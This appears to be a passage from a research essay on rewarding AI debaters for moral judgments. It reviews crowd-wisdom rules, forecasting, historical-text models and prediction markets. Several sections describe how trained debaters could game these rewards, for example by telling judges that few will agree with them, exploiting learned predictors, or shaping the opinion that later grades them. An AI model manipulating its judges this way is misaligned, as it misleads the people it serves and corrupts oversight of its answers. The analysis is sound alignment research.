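People often know something about how others will answer a question, but an ordinary vote doesn't use this knowledge. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Its rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people reject it. If 35% of judges call the sheds wrong but they predicted 20% on average, the rule selects "wrong."

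One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, and the rule selects it.

The same reasoning could apply to the sheds, with some invented numbers.

1. If the sheds are wrong, 35% of people will get the impression that they are. If the sheds are acceptable, only 10% will. Everyone knows these two figures, but nobody knows which one applies.
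2. Before considering their own impression, everyone thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the sheds are wrong.
3. People with the impression that the sheds are wrong raise this chance to 64% and predict that 26% of people will call them wrong. The others lower it to 27% and predict 17%.
4. If the sheds are wrong, the average prediction is 20% and the actual share is 35%, so the rule selects "wrong." If they are acceptable, the average prediction is 18% and the actual share is 10%, so the rule selects "acceptable."

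Prelec and colleagues proved that the right answer to a yes-or-no question always gets more votes than people predict, provided that people reason in this way and don't all vote for it. They also proved that votes and confidence alone can't identify the right answer. In their example, two thirds of people answer yes to each of two questions with 67% confidence, and the rest answer no with 83% confidence, but the right answer is no to one question and yes to the other. People's predictions of the vote make it possible to tell the two questions apart, so the rule can succeed where a reward based only on votes and confidence must fail.

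In tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, but made only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The art results are especially relevant because majorities were too cautious about calling a work expensive. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counted that shared assumption once for every voter. The rule corrected for this by calling a work expensive when only about 25% of people said so.

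Settled moral opinion may be a shared assumption of the same kind, but none of these tests involved ethics. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* notes that researchers have usually applied the method to factual judgments. It is doubtful that the method's assumptions hold for moral judgments.

In the Philadelphia example, people in the minority know a fact that the majority doesn't. Like that minority, vegetarians know they are outnumbered, but so do people who think the Earth is flat. Expecting to be in the minority therefore isn't much evidence of being right. Most meat eaters also know that vegetarians are a minority. When everyone knows roughly how opinion divides, the predictions match the votes and no answer is surprisingly popular.

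People may also be bad at predicting moral opinion. *Biased perceptions of public opinion don’t define echo chambers but reveal systematic differences in political awareness* describes a British quiz in which people estimated the results of opinion surveys. The median respondent was off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with about 23 for random guessing. That is more than the 15-point gap in the chicken example. Averaging many predictions would cancel some of the errors, but not those that most people share.

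One shared error would make the rule useless. According to *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of what words mean to different people, participants mostly expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whatever the true share was. Suppose judges do this for moral questions, and let *x* be the share who call the sheds wrong. The average prediction is then

2/3 × *x* + 1/3 × (1 − *x*)

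The actual share *x* is larger than the average prediction only if *x* is more than one half, so the rule always selects the majority's answer. If 35% of judges call the sheds wrong, for example, the average prediction is 45%, and "wrong" is less popular than predicted.

Other errors could count against a minority view or in its favor. Geiger and colleagues describe an Australian study in which people, especially climate skeptics, greatly overestimated how many others thought climate change wasn't happening. An overestimate like this makes a minority view less likely to be surprisingly popular, while an underestimate makes it more likely, even if the view is terrible. If 15% of people privately hold a racist belief but hide it well enough that others predict only 5%, the racist answer would be surprisingly popular in an anonymous survey.

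*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the method also assumes honest answers. Suppose 18% of judges call the sheds wrong and everyone honestly predicts 20%, so the rule selects "acceptable." If those 18% instead predict that nobody will agree with them, the average prediction falls to 16.4% and the rule selects "wrong." Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that gives people a reason to answer honestly.

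Debaters could still influence the predictions under such a system. If Alice's reward depended on her side being more popular than the judges predicted, she could increase it by telling them that hardly anyone else will agree with her. Saying "Most people aren't ready to hear this" might work quite well, and Bob could say the same about his side.

### Rewarding the answer that nobody knows yet

Irving and colleagues (2018) suggest that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Admitting ignorance shouldn't be enough on its own, because debaters could then win on any question by saying that nothing is certain. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that doesn't conflict with some incomparable advantage of Alaska.

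A long board game shows more precisely how a debater can prove that a question is too hard. Suppose the debaters have 100 moves to establish who would win with the best play, and Alice says that this isn't enough. They play on, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has shown that the question was too hard for this debate.

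In the chicken debate, Alice could argue that the answer depends on how much a bird's pain counts, and that neither debater can establish this in the time available. Bob would then have to establish it. In the board game, the rules determine whether a debater has met such a challenge, but here a judge like Frank may have to decide.

In free-choice debate, "the question is still open" is a third answer. If it beats both "wrong" and "acceptable" more than half the time, training leads both debaters to give it. A user would then learn that the matter is unsettled, which is better than a confident assurance that the sheds are fine. But if "acceptable" beats both other answers, training leads both debaters to stop giving the open answer as well as "wrong".

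Irving and colleagues point out that a developer can measure only half of the problem. Everyone will notice if debaters plead ignorance so often that the system becomes useless, but there may be no sign of it when debaters should plead ignorance and can't persuade the judge.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found an example of an error that people can see. When they gave the untrained model four demonstrations of how to answer, it called 32 of 587 clear-cut moral scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. They could recognize this as a fault because people agree about these scenarios, though a scenario that everyone misjudges would also look clear-cut.

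Irving and colleagues also suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Alice might say that she is 90% sure that lame chickens feel pain but only 60% sure that their pain outweighs the benefit of cheaper food. These estimates would give a user more information than "nobody knows" and show which part of the question needs more thought.

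Calling a question open can also help those who gain from delay. In 1792, a debater skilled at showing that abolition needed more study would have been useful to the slave traders. A developer could have Alice and Bob hold a separate debate about what should happen in the meantime, such as whether farmers may build more sheds. But the same judges would decide that debate, and those who doubt that chickens matter much would probably let farmers keep building.

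## Could the reward wait for a later verdict, or predict it?

Waiting for a later verdict is impractical because successful reforms took decades, far longer than a training run. A widely used AI system could also influence the opinions later used to grade it. Most forecasts made today would predict what people will believe, which may not be right. The most promising alternative is to predict what today's judges would conclude after weeks of thought, because a developer can check those predictions within months.

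### Waiting

A training run lasts weeks or months, but a moral verdict can take decades to change. After the House of Commons first rejected each reform, Parliament took 16 years to abolish the slave trade, 35 to ban bull-baiting, and 61 to give women equal voting rights.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, gets a reward for each, and changes a little before it tries again. A reward that arrives in 2087 comes too late to train a model in 2026. A developer could store the debates and use the verdicts of 2087 to train whatever model exists by then. But that model would learn to argue for moral truths only after people had accepted them, like a debater trained to oppose the slave trade after Parliament had abolished it.

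Old disputes might still help with new ones if a model could learn from them what a mistaken verdict looks like, but there are few to learn from. Suppose a developer collects ten disputes and finds a rule that picks the eventual winner in eight. If the disputes were independent, the rule's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. But they aren't independent, because campaigners for one reform borrowed arguments and members from another. With an average correlation of 0.2 between disputes, ten disputes provide about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3.6, independent ones. Even with four independent disputes, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from 19% to 99%.

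A developer could also use a shorter wait and ask judges to vote again a month after the debate. This might catch people who resisted Alice at first but agreed with her later. Changes in belief can last that long. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

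But a month is too short to show much of a change that takes generations. If support for a claim climbs steadily from 27% to 50% over 61 years, it gains less than 0.4 percentage points a year. To distinguish one year's gain from sampling error, a developer would need two polls of more than 100,000 people each.

### When the system shapes the opinion that grades it

If developers waited until 2087, people would by then have spent sixty years asking AI systems moral questions, and the answers would probably have influenced their moral views.

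Say that without any AI advice, 55% of people would have come to condemn the chicken sheds. The system they consult gives the reform answer only 27% of the time, as a free-choice debater does after training on judges who side with reform in 45% of debates (with *b* at 0.05). If people's final opinions are an average of the two, with weight *a* on the system's answers, then support for reform is

55% − *a* × 28 points

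When *a* is above 18%, support falls below half, so the later verdict is that the sheds are acceptable. The debater is then rewarded for an opinion it helped to create.

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, modeled a gradual version of this problem. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a point in a space with 60 dimensions. So is the "environment", which means the set of values that works best in current conditions. The environment drifts, as when an agricultural economy industrializes, and it sometimes jumps. At each step, four things change a person's values:

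- small random variation
- a pull toward the average values of their social contacts
- a pull toward the environment, as they learn from experience
- a pull toward the assistant's picture of their values

Each update moves the assistant's picture of the person's values only part of the way toward what they value now, so the picture is always somewhat out of date while the person is changing.

Let α be the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the share of the gap that the assistant closes at each step, and *w* the strength of learning from the environment. Tomašev and colleagues solved the equations for one person in a steadily drifting environment. The person's values suit the environment as it was

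(α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

steps ago. Without an assistant's influence, α is 0 and the lag is 1/*w*.

In an extension of the model, institutions also adjust to average opinion, so people who change slowly make their institutions change slowly too. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation." The table applies their formulas with *w* at their default of 0.05. The last column assumes that institutions follow opinion as readily as people learn from the environment.

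| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's updating (λ) | Lag, in steps | Speed of change with responsive institutions, as a share of the outside trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 820 | 2% |

At the default settings (second row), the assistant doubles the lag. An influential assistant does no more harm than that if it updates quickly, but much more if it updates slowly. An assistant that never updates, like a frozen judge, has a λ of 0. The person's values then move at only *w*/(α + *w*) of the environment's speed, which is one third at the default settings, so the gap keeps growing.

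Sudden jumps had similar effects in the simulations. People with more influential assistants took longer to recover, and after a very large jump they did not recover. They kept using their assistants because they judged an assistant by how well it matched their own values, which were out of date in the same way as the assistant's.

The proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull whenever a person's values are far from the environment. This worked in the simulation, where the distance was available. A developer wouldn't know it, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would need a substitute measurement. For moral questions, that measurement would again require an answer key, which developers don't have.

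The environment in this model is also distinct from moral truth. In a slave-trading port in 1750, the values that worked best probably included tolerance of the slave trade, so an abolitionist would count as badly adapted in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the environment moves in the right direction. When it doesn't, for example when a society erodes human rights, an assistant that holds people to their old values could protect them. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that everyone has an assistant, that all assistants have the same settings, and that nobody is born or dies. Leaving out births and deaths matters for a comparison with history, because some moral change happens when younger people replace older ones. The results support the claim that systems anchored to past opinions can slow change, whether or not the change is an improvement.

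### How a group can lock in a mistake

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system and its users could become confident of something false even while good evidence keeps arriving. In the paper's mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown number.

1. Each user receives noisy but unbiased evidence about the number.
2. The AI system learns every user's current opinion and combines them.
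3. It reports the combined opinion to the users.
4. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinion.

The cycle then repeats, and everyone counts the same evidence again. For example, Frank might tell a system that a bird's pain hardly matters, and the system might later repeat this to him as if it were an impartial expert.

Suppose there are *n* users, the system gives each user's opinion a weight of *s*, and each user gives the system's report a weight of *u*, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own view. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if *n* × *s* × *u* is greater than 1. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. Everyone converges on the truth if the product is below 1. When it is above 1, the confidence that the users and the system pass back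 to each other grows exponentially while fresh evidence accumulates at a constant rate, so the evidence soon stops mattering.

In the theorem, "wrong" means anything other than exactly right, so the error could be small. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large *n* doesn't guarantee lock-in.

They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only source was the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, opinions that began in two camps, with an average near the middle, ended tightly clustered at about 0.9. The copies received no new evidence,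 so the simulation shows that a group can reach an extreme consensus without it, but not whether new evidence would prevent one.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They could test three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, and on their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at each. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

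Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems fair. It is also indirect, because less variety in concepts doesn't necessarily mean more agreement. Two people who disagree about chicken farming could use many of the same concepts.

AI systems might also change the question that later judges answer. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any fixed statement of human values will come to misfit the world that AI systems help to create. For example, developers may use "consent" in a rule to mean explicit approval, but users who have grown attached to an assistant might approve things they would otherwise have refused. The chicken question could change in a similar way. If AI research made it cheap to grow chicken meat without birds, people in 2087 might condemn the sheds because nobody needed them anymore. That verdict wouldn't settle whether the sheds were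 wrong in 2026, when closing them would have made food more expensive.

A developer could try to measure the contamination by comparing people who receive AI advice with people who don't. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters what a chatbot tells some of its users. This could work for a few months, but over sixty years the people without AI advice would talk to people who had received it and read what they wrote, so no group would stay uninfluenced.

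### What judges would conclude with more time

A forecast of the later verdict avoids the long wait and can draw on much more than one panel's votes, including old polls and centuries of writing. But the limit on outcome-based protocols still applies.

An early proposal was to predict the same judges' more careful opinions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, suggested collecting many quick judgments and fewer slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones. They tested the idea on two tasks with checkable answers, making rough numerical estimates and judging whether political statements were true.

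For the chicken debate, a developer could ask thousands of judges to vote after twenty minutes, and pay fifty others to spend a month reading, visiting farms and arguing with each other before they vote. A model could learn to predict the verdicts reached after a month, and its predictions would be used as the reward.

Such a reward would predict opinion, but opinion closer to reflective equilibrium than a quick vote. If moral truth is simply what people would accept at reflective equilibrium, this is a step toward predicting truth. A month is still far short of unlimited thought. If 30% of judges favor reform after twenty minutes, 38% after a day and 44% after a month, the figure might eventually pass 50%, or it might stop at 45%. A judge like Frank might not change his mind at all.

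A debater could exploit the predictor. If the debates that slowly changed people's minds often included personal stories, the predictor might reward stories in general, and Alice and Bob would both start telling them. A developer could catch and correct this by having real month-long panels judge a random sample of new debates, then retraining the predictor on the results. But nobody can check a forecast of the next century's opinions this way.

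### Training on nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the pattern of moral change from history. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained a small model and a large one on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. They gave each model a questionnaire built from 5,104 moral questions and summarized its answers in 19 scores, such as how strongly the answers favor loyalty to a group.

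They then set three tasks for an AI system that sees each century's moral preferences in turn.

- In the "follow" task, the system has to match the values of the current century.
- In the "predict" task, it also gets credit for matching later centuries.
- In the "coevolve" task, the system influences a simulated population while learning from it. It scores well if the population's values still come close to those of later centuries.

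The simplest method retrains the system on each new century's preferences. Two others predict later preferences from past changes and train the system on those predictions. The table gives scores for versions that used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on choices between two answers.

| Task | Highest possible score | Following the present | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
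|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | 45 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation didn't help with prediction here. With RLHF instead of DPO, second-order extrapolation beat following on the predict task by 29.5 to 23.3, but neither did as well as following with DPO. Some RLHF runs also damaged the model so badly that it stopped following instructions. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

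Extrapolation is unlikely to find a late-accepted claim early. For example, we could record each century's answer to a moral question as +1 for yes or −1 for no. If the last two answers were −1 and then +1, a straight line through them continues to +3, a stronger yes. If both were −1, it continues to −1, so the line never predicts a change that hasn't already begun.

A curve through three answers can predict a reversal, but not necessarily a sensible one. If people accepted slavery in the 18th century and rejected it in the 19th and 20th, the curve predicts that they will accept it in the 21st. If all three answers are the same, the curve predicts that answer again. Since most people in each of these centuries presumably thought it acceptable to raise chickens for meat, both methods would favor Bob.

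A century is also a long step. Support for Prohibition and for eugenics rose and fell in less than a century, so a model of the whole 20th century mixes those views with the ones that replaced them.

The models may not represent the past well. The researchers built them from Llama 3, which had already learned modern opinions, and used another modern model to clean the old texts and put them into modern English. Asked how God and the king were related, the 13th-century model answered that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be God's appointee, which sounds more like a recent textbook than someone from the 13th century. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends only to a limited extent and that the texts are almost entirely in English.

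Even with perfect models, *ProgressGym* would reward predictions of opinion. It scores a system by how closely it matches later centuries' values, and the researchers deliberately avoid assuming which direction of change is better. If slavery had returned in the 20th century, a system that predicted its return would have scored well. If a developer used a forecast of the 22nd century as a judge, the debaters would also learn to say whatever the forecast scored highly, which is the usual problem with learned judges.

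In *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues note that history gives researchers "only one single trajectory" to learn from. They add that new moral concepts, which extrapolation can't supply, seem to be a major cause of progress, and suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy. Alice has a similar purpose, but the developer still needs a way to judge her arguments.

### Arguments from harm and fairness

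Another kind of forecast is based on the arguments for a position instead of its past popularity. In *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that arguments about harm and fairness appeal to people across the political spectrum, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. A position with better harm and fairness arguments than its opposite can therefore win converts on both sides, and should gain support over time.

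They tested this on 44 years of American polling about 74 moral issues. Positions with an advantage in harm and fairness arguments tended to gain support among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a larger advantage gained it faster. This record is better than extrapolation's, and the theory can in principle identify a position before its support starts to rise.

However, people's ideas about which arguments fit a position may reflect recent opinion. Once most people accept gay marriage, the fairness argument for it seems obvious. A stricter test would collect people's ratings of the arguments first, then compare those ratings with polls taken decades later.

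The theory explains changes of opinion by reasons, which is more reassuring than explaining them by fashion. But it still predicts which arguments will persuade people, and some persuasive arguments about harm supported bad policies. Prohibitionists argued that drink ruined families, and defenders of compulsory sterilization said it would spare later generations from suffering.

In the chicken debate, the harm argument for closing the sheds is obvious to anyone who counts harm to birds, but Frank might think more expensive food does more harm. The ratings would therefore depend partly on the disagreement the debate was supposed to resolve.

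How easily a debater could exploit the ratings depends on when people give them. If people rated the arguments after each debate, Alice and Bob would learn to describe everything as harm or unfairness, and Bob would talk constantly about poor families and struggling farmers. If the developer fixed the ratings beforehand, the debaters couldn't influence them, but the debate would have no purpose because the reward would depend only on which side a debater chose, not on what it said.

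### Appiah's three signs

In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), a newspaper essay, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that a practice is heading for condemnation:

- People have already heard the arguments against it, often for a long time.
- Its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of making a moral case.
- People who benefit from it avoid learning facts that might trouble them.

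Appiah named industrial meat production as one of four likely candidates, so Alice could cite him.

The signs fit the British slave trade fairly well. Thomas Grosvenor's remark about the mutton chop, for example, was an appeal to convenience. The signs fit bull-baiting less well, because William Windham's complaint about fox-hunting gentlemen was a moral argument.

Drinking alcohol would also have shown the signs in 1910. Temperance campaigners had been making their case for most of a century, drinkers could defend the habit by appealing to custom and human nature, and few people in a saloon wanted to think about the families of drunkards. Prohibition followed within ten years, so a forecast that opinion would turn against drinking would have been correct, though not for long. Compulsory sterilization probably would not have shown the signs, because its defenders made a moral case for it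 and were proud of it.

Appiah's signs seem useful for deciding which practices deserve a closer look, but they would be easy to exploit as a reward. If Bob lost points whenever he appealed to tradition or necessity, he would learn to give a moral defense of the sheds instead, as James Henry Hammond did for slavery in 1845. One of the signs would then disappear without any change in how the birds live.

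### Markets that settle without an answer

In an ordinary prediction market, forecasters make money by moving the market's estimate toward what eventually happens. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market for questions whose answers nobody can check.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts and states a probability.
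2. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If this probability is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average.
3. The final forecast stands in for the truth. Earlier forecasters gain by having moved the estimate toward it and lose by having moved it away.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

If the final forecast is *r*, a forecaster who moves the market's estimate from *q₀* to *q* earns

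*r* ln(*q*/*q₀*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q₀*))

Suppose the market puts the chance that the chicken sheds are wrong at 20%, and Ruth raises it to 40%. She earns 0.30 if the final forecast is 60% and loses 0.19 if it is 10%.

The final forecaster's opinion is a reasonable substitute for the truth because they have seen everyone else's forecasts and also have some information of their own. But this gives earlier forecasters a reason to mislead the final one, for example by exaggerating, because agreement earns more when both forecasts are confident. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if the final forecaster has enough independent information that the earlier ones lack, everyone does best by being honest, provided that the others are honest too. Forecasters who all repeat the opening estimate earn nothing, because they are paid for improving it.

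The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational and start from the same beliefs. It also assumes that each has some private information about the truth and that, once the truth is known, one person's information doesn't help predict another's. This last assumption is plausible for many factual questions, but people who grew up in the same society share many moral mistakes. If most forecasters are like Frank, Ruth will make money by predicting what Frank would say.

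*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, classes the design as a way of scoring people against their peers rather than as a traditional market. It also considers the simpler idea of settling an ordinary market at its own final price. Researchers did this with a market on whether scientific results would replicate, because the replications took too long. The market turned out to have predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its traders had expected real results to settle their bets. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence about markets whose traders know that no result is coming, which the review calls bubbles.

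A self-resolving market might work better on a factual question, such as whether most people in 2087 will condemn the sheds. Forecasters could have different information, for example about new farming methods or what young people eat, and the market could pay them without waiting for 2087. But the market would still be forecasting opinion, and the forecast could rise because someone had invented a cheap substitute for chicken.

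If Alice's reward were the market's estimate after her debate with Bob, she would gain by convincing forecasters that her side would become popular. She could do that by citing trends in teenagers' diets, without giving any reason to think the sheds are wrong. People who saw the estimate rise might also take it as a hint about what to believe, and so help make the forecast come true.
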